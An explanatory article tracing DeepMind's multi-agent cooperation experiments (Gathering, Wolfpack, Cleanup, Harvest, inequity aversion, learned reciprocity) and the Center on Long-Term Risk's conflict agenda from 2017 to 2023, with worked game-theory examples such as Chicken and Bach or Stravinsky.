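# How DeepMind's cooperative AI research and the Center on Long-Term Risk's conflict agenda framed multi-agent safety, 2017–2023

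## The two research groups and the game theory they share

Multi-agent safety is the part of AI safety research that studies harm arising from interactions between AI systems. Two companies might each train a negotiating agent that serves its owner faithfully, but the agents might still fail to close a deal that both owners wanted. With more powerful systems and larger stakes, the same kind of failure could lead to war or to someone carrying out a threat. Such situations are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

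Two groups worked on this problem between 2017 and 2023. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained simulated agents to see when they would learn to cooperate. Staff at a small charity, which took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, feared catastrophic conflict between future AI systems and analysed it as failed bargaining. The groups began separately and their approaches differed from the start, although both built on the same few pieces of elementary game theory.

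### Two separate beginnings

Joel Leibo interned at DeepMind in 2010 and joined full time after finishing a doctorate at MIT in 2013, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's seminar notice *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). Thore Graepel, previously at Microsoft Research, arrived in 2015 and led the multi-agent research team, as CogX's profile *Thore Graepel* records. Both co-wrote the group's founding paper on cooperation, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which studied cooperation as behaviour that agents have to learn. Edward Hughes, a theoretical physicist by training, was first author of a follow-up, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018).

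The questions behind this work came from social science. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's blog post on the 2017 paper, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) presented their trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational agent of economics. They hoped that such models would help people understand and control the economy, traffic and the environment. The post does not mention dangers from advanced AI. Graepel had a further reason, which concerned AI itself, and argues in *About me* that human intelligence evolved amid cooperation and competition, so designers who want intelligent agents need to build them worlds with other agents inside.

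CLR's history is more complicated, and for most of it the group had other names. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers founded the group in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. For years it was called the Foundational Research Institute and was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) The foundation had run projects on global health and animal welfare before it turned to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In its review of 2019, the foundation reported that its research that year had dealt mainly with s-risks from conflicts involving advanced AI. It also reported that it had moved from Berlin to London, had a team of six, and had hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics,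 part-time.

Clifton was the main author of the group's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), which appeared as a series of blog posts from December 2019 and as a single document the following month. "Transformative" here means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The group took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020, so the agenda first came out under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name. In its announcement, CLR (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size, and said it had left "suffering" out of the new one because academics tend to associate the word with direct charity and activism. CLR became an independent British charity only at the end of 2021.

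The two groups were mostly separate but had some contact. DeepMind researchers attended a workshop that the foundation held near San Francisco in May 2019, and the 2017 DeepMind paper thanks Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, for discussions. Clifton cited both the 2017 and the 2018 DeepMind papers as signs that machine learning researchers were taking an interest in cooperation. But DeepMind's researchers wanted to explain how cooperation emerges, while the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to prevent its worst failures.

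### Equilibrium, efficiency and learning

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Game theorists represent outcomes as payoffs, numbers that are higher the more a player likes the outcome. The best-known example of a game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Leibo and colleagues' version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years.

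Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year, whatever the other suspect does. Both therefore testify and serve two years each, though they would have served only one each if both had stayed silent. Clifton's agenda contains the same game with the same numbers, written as negative payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual testimony is one, since a suspect who switched to silence would serve three years instead of two. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual testimony is not Pareto-optimal, because both suspects prefer mutual silence. Neither property implies the other. Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee fairness, since an outcome that gives one player everything can qualify.

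In textbook game theory the players know the payoffs and reason their way to a strategy. DeepMind's players had to find one by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so as to collect more reward in the long run. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. They improved it with this rule:

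Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward r that the agent has just received, plus its highest estimate for the new situation s′, weighted by γ, minus its previous estimate. The number α sets how far one error moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random in case a better one exists.

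Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, each from its own reward. As one agent changes its behaviour, the world that the others are learning about changes too, a difficulty that a lone learner does not face. Leibo and colleagues accepted this and let each agent treat the other as part of the environment. Their agents do not reason about what the other is learning or what it thinks of them. The researchers described this as a form of bounded rationality, which suited their aim of finding out what social effects a given learning rule produces, rather than what a player ought to do. A policy is still a strategy in the game theorist's sense, so the concept of equilibrium still applies, but two learners are not guaranteed to settle on an equilibrium, or on a good one.

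Clifton was more interested in agents that do model one another and can make credible promises and threats. But Clifton warned that powerful AI systems may not behave like the rational players of game theory, particularly if their decisions come from a mix of learned rules of thumb or involve human overseers.

### The social dilemma inequalities

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one member of a family. In a two-player game where each player either cooperates or defects, four payoffs matter. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Such a game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

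1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Leibo's group and Clifton both took these inequalities from a 2002 article by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, so the two research programmes use the same definition and the same symbols.

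Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Fear, P − S, is what a player saves by defecting against a partner who defects. Leibo and colleagues illustrated the possible combinations with three classic games. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the payoff to the player whose move is listed first.

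| Moves | General form | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | R, R | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | S, T | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | T, S | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Defect, defect | P, P | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Greed (T − R) | | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fear (P − S) | | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both motives favor defection, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Clifton gives the arms race as a standard example. Two states would both be better off disarmed, but each arms because it doesn't want to disarm while its rival builds up.

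Stag Hunt has fear without greed. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who hunts stag alone goes hungry, while either can catch a hare without help. A hunter who deserts a partner who is sure to turn up gets 3 instead of 4, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag only if the other is more likely than not to do the same, so the obstacle to the better equilibrium is the players' doubt about each other.

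### Chicken, worked through

Chicken has greed without fear. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or drive on (defect). If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

Neither mutual swerving nor the crash is an equilibrium, since either driver could move from 3 to 4 by driving on in the first case, or from 0 to 1 by swerving in the second. If each driver picks a definite move, the only stable outcomes are (4, 1) and (1, 4), in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

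There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. Suppose the other driver drives on with probability q. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q, and driving on has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) + 0q = 4 − 4q. A driver is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at q = ½. So each driver drives on half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the drivers crash one time in four. Each driver's expected payoff is (3 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2, which is less than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

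Clifton used a harsher version in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. By the same calculation, each driver now defects one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred games, and each expects to lose only 0.1 compared with mutual swerving. (These payoffs narrowly miss the definition, since 2R and T + S are both 0 and the third inequality requires 2R to be greater.) In equilibrium, making the crash worse makes it rarer. This is somewhat reassuring if the game is played many times for modest stakes, but much less so if it is played once and the crash is a war between powerful AI systems.

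The calculation also assumes that the drivers are playing the same equilibrium, which they may not be. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both drive on and are certain to crash. Clifton counts this coordination failure and the randomising equilibrium as two ways Chicken can end in disaster.

### Bargaining problems

The game Bach or Stravinsky isolates the problem of two rival equilibria. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The version below comes from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers from both CLR and DeepMind.

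| | Second friend: Bach | Second friend: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First friend: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First friend: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Going to either concert together is an equilibrium, and both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences, although they all want an agreement.

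If the friends cannot communicate and each randomises as the equilibrium requires, each picks their own favourite three times in five. They then miss each other 52% of the time and expect a payoff of 1.2 apiece, which is less than either would get by giving in. If they instead follow a coin toss that both can see, with heads for Bach and tails for Stravinsky, each expects 2.5. Stastny and colleagues regard this as the most reasonable solution, because it gives the highest possible total and treats the two alike. It works well because the game is symmetric, meaning that every outcome that favours one friend has a mirror image that favours the other. Asymmetric bargaining problems have no such obvious solution.

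Bach or Stravinsky is not a social dilemma. Here, defecting means insisting on one's own favourite, and cooperating means yielding to the other friend's. If both friends insist, or both yield, they end up at different concerts and get 0 each. R is therefore no greater than P, so the first inequality fails.

In Chicken, mutual yielding does benefit both drivers, and the game passes all four tests with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues chose. It also has two Pareto-optimal equilibria, (4, 1) and (1, 4), which the drivers rank in opposite order, so it is a bargaining problem as well as a social dilemma. The two models overlap here but lead to different solutions. If the drivers treat the game as a bargaining problem and toss a coin to decide who swerves, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, and neither has a reason to ignore the result. If they treat it as a social dilemma and both swerve,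 each gets the better payoff of 3, but in a single game they need some way to secure mutual swerving, because each can still gain by driving on.

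## DeepMind's first experiments: cooperation as learned behaviour

In the game of Chicken, a driver cooperates by swerving, a single move that takes no practice. Most real cooperation is harder to carry out. Two fishing crews that share a lake cooperate through hundreds of small decisions over a season about where to fish, when to stop and how to react to the other boat. Leibo and colleagues thought the classic games left out too much of this, so they designed their 2017 experiments to include it.

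### Five complaints about matrix games

Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken are matrix games, meaning that a small table of payoffs describes them completely. Leibo and colleagues listed five ways in which real social dilemmas differ from them:

1. Real dilemmas extend over time.
2. "Cooperate" and "defect" are labels for policies, not for single actions. Turning a boat to the left is neither.
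3. Cooperation can come in degrees. A crew can overfish slightly or ruinously.
4. Decisions are only roughly simultaneous. One crew can see what the other is starting to do and respond to it.
5. Each player sees only part of the situation, and only part of what the others are doing.

Leibo and colleagues accept that if sequential games led to the same conclusions as matrix games, researchers should keep using matrix games, which are simpler. They argue that the conclusions differ because agents in a sequential game must learn how to cooperate or defect while still learning which gives the better outcome. One may be much harder to learn than the other. In a matrix game both are equally easy, and changing the payoffs can't represent the difference, because a payoff measures how good an outcome is, not how hard it is to bring about.

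Field studies of long-lived fisheries offer support for this from outside computer science. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a later review that Leibo co-wrote, notes that the rules in these fisheries mostly concern where, when and how to fish and seldom how much. A game in which the only choice is how much to take cannot represent such rules. The review also recognises the advantages of the older matrix games, which come with a theory of optimal play to compare people against and which laboratories all over the world can run in exactly the same form. DeepMind's games are too complicated to solve mathematically, so researchers have to train agents and watch what happens.

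### What makes a game a sequential social dilemma

A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played over many steps, where cooperating or defecting is a course of behaviour that players must learn. Leibo and colleagues based their formal definition on the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of moving between states given those actions, and a reward for each player at each step. A matrix game is a Markov game with only one state.

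The difficulty is that a Markov game has no move labelled "cooperate". The actions are things like stepping forward or turning left. The definition gets round this in four stages:

1. Choose a measure of social behaviour, such as aggressiveness, that assigns a number to every policy.
2. Set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperators and policies above the higher one as defectors. Those in between count as neither.
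3. Play the policies against each other and record each player's expected discounted reward, Σ γᵗrₜ. The pairings supply the four payoffs R, P, S and T.
4. Test these four numbers against the social dilemma inequalities. If they pass from at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues call the resulting table an empirical payoff matrix. Quite different games can produce the same matrix, which is very important to their argument.

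The test establishes only that a choice between two particular kinds of policy is a dilemma, and doesn't cover policies that nobody has trained. It can still correct mistaken intuitions about a game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it for larger groups to Externality Mushrooms, a DeepMind game in which players can eat mushrooms that reward only themselves or mushrooms that reward everyone. The game looks like a dilemma, but it failed the test because selfish players generally did better by cooperating. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so a player who eats the shared kind benefits later when the others eat them too.

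### Gathering

In Gathering, two players move around a small two-dimensional map and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Each apple grows back a fixed number of time steps after a player takes it. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits "tag" a player, who then leaves the game for a fixed time. Tagging itself earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

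Each player had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values described in the previous section. The network received a coloured image of the map, reaching 15 squares ahead of the player and 10 to either side, and chose among eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing and standing still. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. At first the players chose every action at random, and the share of random actions then fell gradually to one in ten. Training lasted 40 million time steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 time steps each.

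Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the rate at which agents fired the beam while both players were in the game. They varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out (the "conflict cost"). Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or the conflict cost was high, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful or the conflict cost was low. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

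Making conflict more harmful increases aggression in Gathering, whereas in Chicken a worse crash makes crashes rarer in equilibrium. A crash hurts both drivers, but in Gathering a longer absence harms the tagged player and benefits the attacker, who gets more time alone with the apples. Greater harm from conflict deters aggression only if the aggressor expects to suffer some of it.

To find the payoff matrices, the researchers took their cooperators from the settings that had produced peaceful agents and their defectors from those that had produced aggressive ones. They paired these policies repeatedly until the average payoffs settled, and did this for each combination of apple regrowth and conflict cost. Some combinations were not social dilemmas. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed was the temptation to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear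 arose because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never got time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tended to take turns tagging each other, so each got some.

### Wolfpack

Wolfpack has two players, the wolves, who chase a third, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers explain the larger reward by saying that a lone wolf can kill the prey but may lose the carcass to scavengers, whereas two wolves can guard it. Hunting alone counts as defecting, and the researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

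The agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. They learned to do this in two ways that nobody had programmed. Sometimes the wolves met first and went after the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until the other arrived. In a matrix game, both would be the single action "cooperate".

Leibo and colleagues then built payoff matrices as before, using agents trained with a large bonus and radius as cooperators and agents trained with a small bonus and radius as defectors. Depending on the settings, they found all three classic dilemmas: Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken.

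So both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A game theorist who saw only the matrices would treat them as the same problem and expect the same things to help or hinder cooperation in both. The third experiment tested that expectation.

### Network size and the difficulty of defecting

In this experiment the researchers changed the agents instead of the games. They varied how heavily the agents discounted future rewards, how much past experience they stored to learn from, and how many hidden units their networks had.

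| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of the future | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Patience probably led to more defection in Gathering because tagging benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. Where apples were extremely abundant, even patient agents stayed peaceful, since one agent could not collect apples as fast as they appeared. Extra experience helped agents in Gathering dodge the beam, which benefits more from practice than aiming does, and gave the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

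Network size was the only change that had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but tagging a moving opponent requires tracking it, lining up and firing. Defection is therefore the harder skill, and a larger network is better able to learn it. In Wolfpack, hunting as a pack requires attention to a partner that a lone hunter can ignore, so the extra capacity goes into cooperation.

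The same change had opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff matrix, and the matrix does not include the difference in difficulty that would account for this. This is the paper's best evidence for studying cooperation as learned behaviour. However, the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and did not test it separately by changing only the difficulty of aiming or of hunting together.

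A larger network did not make the agents more intelligent in any broad sense. Leibo told Bloomberg News that they had no short-term memory and could not infer each other's intentions (*Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*, 2017). Leibo and colleagues suggest that the model covers only cooperation that arises from habit rather than deliberation.

### Inequity aversion: rewards with envy and guilt

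The 2017 experiments showed when selfish learners would fight or cooperate, but not how to make them cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't, least of all in groups larger than two. Hughes and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 with groups of five.

They used two games in which players again collect apples worth 1 each. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Each game starts with the river just past that point, so somebody has to leave the field and clean before anyone can collect apples. In Harvest, which Julien Perolat and colleagues had introduced in a 2017 study of shared resources, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. With three or more apples within two squares, the chance of regrowth is 5% per step. With one it is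 0.5%, and with none it is zero, so a patch never recovers once players strip it bare. In both games a player can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

A two-by-two matrix cannot represent five players, so Hughes and colleagues plotted what a player would earn by cooperating or by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. In a social dilemma, players must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than they would by cooperating alone. Defecting must also earn a player more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. Both games met these conditions. Willis and colleagues later confirmed with seven players that Cleanup and a version of Harvest are social dilemmas. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, a 2026 paper, also found that two cooperators in a small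 Harvest game earned about 0.3 each per step, compared with about 0.06 for two defectors.

Ordinary selfish agents do badly in these games. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) reports that they ended up with a total reward of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if all its members grab apples as fast as they can.

Hughes and colleagues borrowed their remedy from behavioural economics. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, including, to a lesser degree, those in their own favour. For agent i in a group of N, the adapted formula is

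uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents j. Here rᵢ is the reward from the game and uᵢ is the reward that the agent actually learns from. The weight α (no relation to the learning rate in the previous section) sets the penalty for being behind others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The weight β sets the penalty for being ahead, or guilt. Because players eat their apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals of recent reward, in which older rewards gradually fade:

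eⱼ(now) = γλ · eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

λ helps set how fast the agents' running totals fade. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. On that step, guilt subtracts 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 from the leader's reward, while envy subtracts (5/4) × 8 = 10 from the reward of each of the others.

The guilt penalty worked better in Cleanup, and the envy penalty worked better in Harvest. In Cleanup, five agents with guilt solved the problem without relying on punishment. Two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than selfish agents did. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly. Envy improved them much more, and one envious agent among five was enough because it fined the agents that took too much.

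Hughes and colleagues trace this to what agents learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that feels the guilt penalty soon learns that cleaning removes it, because cleaning produces apples for the others. Fining a freeloader may discourage it from eating, but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to learn restraint, and they can learn it from a fine that arrives as they overharvest. When the researchers delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that the penalties work by immediately punishing behaviour whose real damage comes much later.

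Some simple algebra in the paper's appendix helps to explain why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c and a defector earns more, d, and that k of the N players cooperate. A defector is then ahead of the group average by (d − c)k/N. If guilt takes away g times that lead, the defector is left with

d − g(d − c)k/N

which is less than c once k/N is greater than 1/g. Guilt therefore makes cooperation pay only when enough others are cooperating already. (A weight of 0.05 sounds too small for this, but the penalty recurs at every step until the lead has faded. If running totals shrank by 5% a step, one apple's lead would cost 0.05 × 20 = 1 in the end, as much as the apple was worth.)

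Both remedies have drawbacks. Envious agents in Harvest lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues admit, and a group needs a large share of them for the method to work. Every agent also has to see how much reward the others get, an assumption that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) sets out to remove. The Harvest result may also depend on the details of the set-up. In a comparison reported in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), inequity-averse agents in that game had eaten nearly all the apples by the end.

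Hughes and colleagues put such preferences in by hand, whereas *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* describes an attempt to evolve them. When each agent evolved its own additional rewards, selected for its individual success, and played with random partners, the groups did no better than selfish agents in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. When all the agents shared one set of additional rewards, selected for the group's total return, they did as well as agents with hand-designed preferences.

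### Learned reciprocity

People also cooperate because others treat them well or badly in return. The standard model of this is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates on its first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it requires a clear last move to copy, which Cleanup doesn't have. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built agents that could reciprocate in a similar way without one.

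They trained two kinds of agent together. Innovators are selfish and learn only from the game's reward. Imitators receive the same reward plus a penalty for being more or less "nice" than the innovator:

penalty = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

In one version the researchers wrote the measure of niceness themselves, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned, and in the other the imitator learned it. A second neural network estimated how much future reward the imitator could expect in a given state, V(s), and how much it could expect once the innovator had taken a particular action there, Q(s, a). The niceness of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better off it leaves the imitator. An agent's overall niceness is the sum over its past actions, with each losing 5% of its weight per step. An unkind act therefore counts for half as much after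 about 14 steps, so imitators both retaliate and forgive quickly.

The innovator receives no reward for being nice, but when it behaves badly, the imitators soon do too, and its own income falls. It can learn from this within a single game.

Eccles and colleagues first tried the method in Coins, a two-player game on a five-by-five grid. Picking up any coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Both versions of the imitator led to higher total rewards than selfish agents achieved. The learned measure also identified the harmful behaviour, averaging −0.35 for taking a coin of the other player's colour and almost exactly zero for taking one's own coin or none.

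In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators. The group cleaned and earned far more than selfish agents did. In a typical game, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators joined in. In Harvest, the researchers measured the average time at which apples were eaten, as a fraction of the game's length. Perfectly even harvesting would give 0.5, but selfish agents scored 0.1 because they stripped the trees almost at once. Groups with imitators also harvested too quickly at first, then recovered as the imitators learned to recognise sustainable harvesting.

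To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' actions in Cleanup and used it to estimate how strongly each agent influenced the others. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for influence in the other direction or between imitators. With the learned measure, the figures were 0.35 and about 0.2. Selfish agents influenced each other at 0.27, so the innovator's influence with the learned measure was only modestly higher than the influence between agents that don't reciprocate.

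Cooperation also lasted only as long as the imitators were there. When the researchers put several copies of a trained, cooperative innovator into Cleanup and let them keep learning, the copies soon stopped cleaning. The innovator had learned a good response to its companions, but it was the imitators, with reciprocity built into their rewards, that sustained cooperation.

An earlier method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich still did better in Coins, solving the dilemma perfectly. It trains one fully cooperative policy and one fully selfish policy in advance and switches between them, which gives the other player a much clearer signal. Eccles and colleagues argue that their method suits more complicated games, where cooperation comes in degrees and there may be no accurate model to plan with. However, their method requires that imitators can observe the innovator's situation and actions,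 and that both have the same actions and payoffs available.

### Explaining cooperation, and what that left out

These experiments were meant mainly as social science. Leibo and colleagues write that they "take a descriptive view", and they did not try to invent a better learning algorithm. They considered the shifting environment that independent learners face "a feature, not a bug", because real people face the same thing. DeepMind's blog post had named the economy, traffic and the environment as applications. The paper adds the management of renewable resources, where policymakers might want to know how hard it is to learn sustainable behaviour as well as how large its benefits are.

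By 2018 the research also had an engineering aim. Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand which individual tendencies lead human groups to cooperate, and to build agents with those tendencies, in the hope that they would handle complex group tasks in a human-like way. They did not train every agent to maximise the group's total reward, because that would have assumed the altruism they were trying to explain.

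The 2018 paper checked its account of human cooperation against human behaviour in one experiment, a simple sharing game. Guilty agents gave away some of their own apples, as most people do in the laboratory, while selfish agents did not. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported a tougher test, in which 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. People cleaned and earned significantly more when they could tell one another apart and see how much each had contributed than when they were anonymous. The researchers point out that neither inequity aversion nor learned reciprocity predicts this difference, because guilty agents respond to how rewards are distributed and imitators respond to how nicely others behave, whoever those others are. The effect did appear in agents that lost reward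 mainly for cleaning less than the group average, which gave them something like a reputation to protect. Like the human players, these agents took turns cleaning.

The earlier mechanisms are therefore better evidence about what is enough to make learning agents cooperate than about why people cooperate. This evidence is still useful for building cooperative machines, which became a central aim of DeepMind's broader 2020 programme.

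In the 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues do not discuss catastrophe, threats, or agents trained by rival developers. The worst that can happen to a player in Gathering is to be removed briefly and miss some apples. A player can attack, but it cannot threaten to attack if it does not get its way, and it has no memory with which to track whether the other player has given in. Both agents use the same learning algorithm and learn together, so neither has to deal with a partner that a competitor designed in secret. It is also fairly obvious in each game what cooperation would look like, a simplification that later drew criticism.

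## DeepMind's 2020 programme: cooperation as a set of skills

Guilt helped agents cooperate in Cleanup and envy helped them in Harvest, but neither worked well in both games. In December 2020, four of the researchers behind those experiments, Leibo, Hughes, Graepel and Kevin McKee, joined four others to propose a field that would study cooperation more generally. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treated cooperation as a set of skills that researchers could build into machines, or use machines to strengthen in people.

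The lead author, Allan Dafoe, worked outside DeepMind, at the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The group wrote a first draft in August 2019 and prepared the 2020 version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Graepel and Dafoe (2020) gave the workshop's opening talk, which had the same title as the paper.

The new programme aimed to increase cooperation, whereas the 2017 experiments had set out to describe how it arises. It would do this by developing agents that cooperate well, tools such as translation and reputation systems, and insights into how groups make decisions. The paper mentions the 2017 and 2018 experiments only in passing, but it keeps their method. The researchers, who describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in the achievements of deep learning", wanted training environments in which agents need cooperative skills to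 succeed and those skills can be measured.

Much of the rest came from political science, which has long studied how promises become credible and why rational parties fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. It also studies how people change the rules they live under, which the agents in Gathering and Cleanup could not do. James Fearon, a political scientist known for work on the causes of war, spoke at the same workshop. Dafoe and colleagues report his conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is harder and more important than playing a given game well.

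### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a precise definition because they feared the term would otherwise become an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that covered trustworthy AI, beneficial AI and much else.

The main distinction in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is between vertical and horizontal coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal (a person or organisation with the right to decide) and the machine that serves it. Horizontal coordination is between several principals, all of whose preferences count. Suppose two people each have an AI assistant that arranges their meetings. An assistant that keeps booking Fridays when its owner wants them free has failed at vertical coordination. The failure is horizontal if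 both assistants follow their owners' wishes exactly and still can't settle on a time, and making either assistant more obedient will not fix it.

AI alignment research works on the vertical problem by trying to give the machine the preferences its principal intends. If it succeeds, human and machine want the same things and have no conflict to manage, which makes this an edge case for the study of cooperation. If it fails, researchers turn to control methods that let the human's preferences prevail anyway. Neither approach helps with two principals who disagree, because neither principal has authority over the other. Cooperative AI therefore takes the parties' fundamental preferences as given and leaves most alignment work outside its scope. The Cooperative AI Foundation still expects students in its current introductory course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, to be able to explain why alignment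 may not be enough when there are many agents.

Cooperative skills are not completely separate from preferences. A machine that bargains for someone has to know what that person wants, so Dafoe and colleagues discuss research on learning human preferences as part of cooperation. The 2018 experiments are also hard to classify, because adding guilt or envy to an agent's reward looks like changing its preferences. The apples can be treated as what the agent's owner wants, and the guilt as part of the agent's design. But an owner who cares only about apples may not want a guilty agent, since others can exploit it. In DeepMind's simulations, the researchers designed every agent, so this conflict between owners did not arise.

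### The games that machine learning favoured

The most famous successes of multi-agent AI were in backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two-player games of this kind are mathematically convenient because a strategy that secures the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy and can be computed efficiently. But they leave no room for cooperation, and Dafoe and colleagues argue that they are rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two moves each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Adding a third player usually makes cooperation possible even in a fight, since two can join forces against the third.

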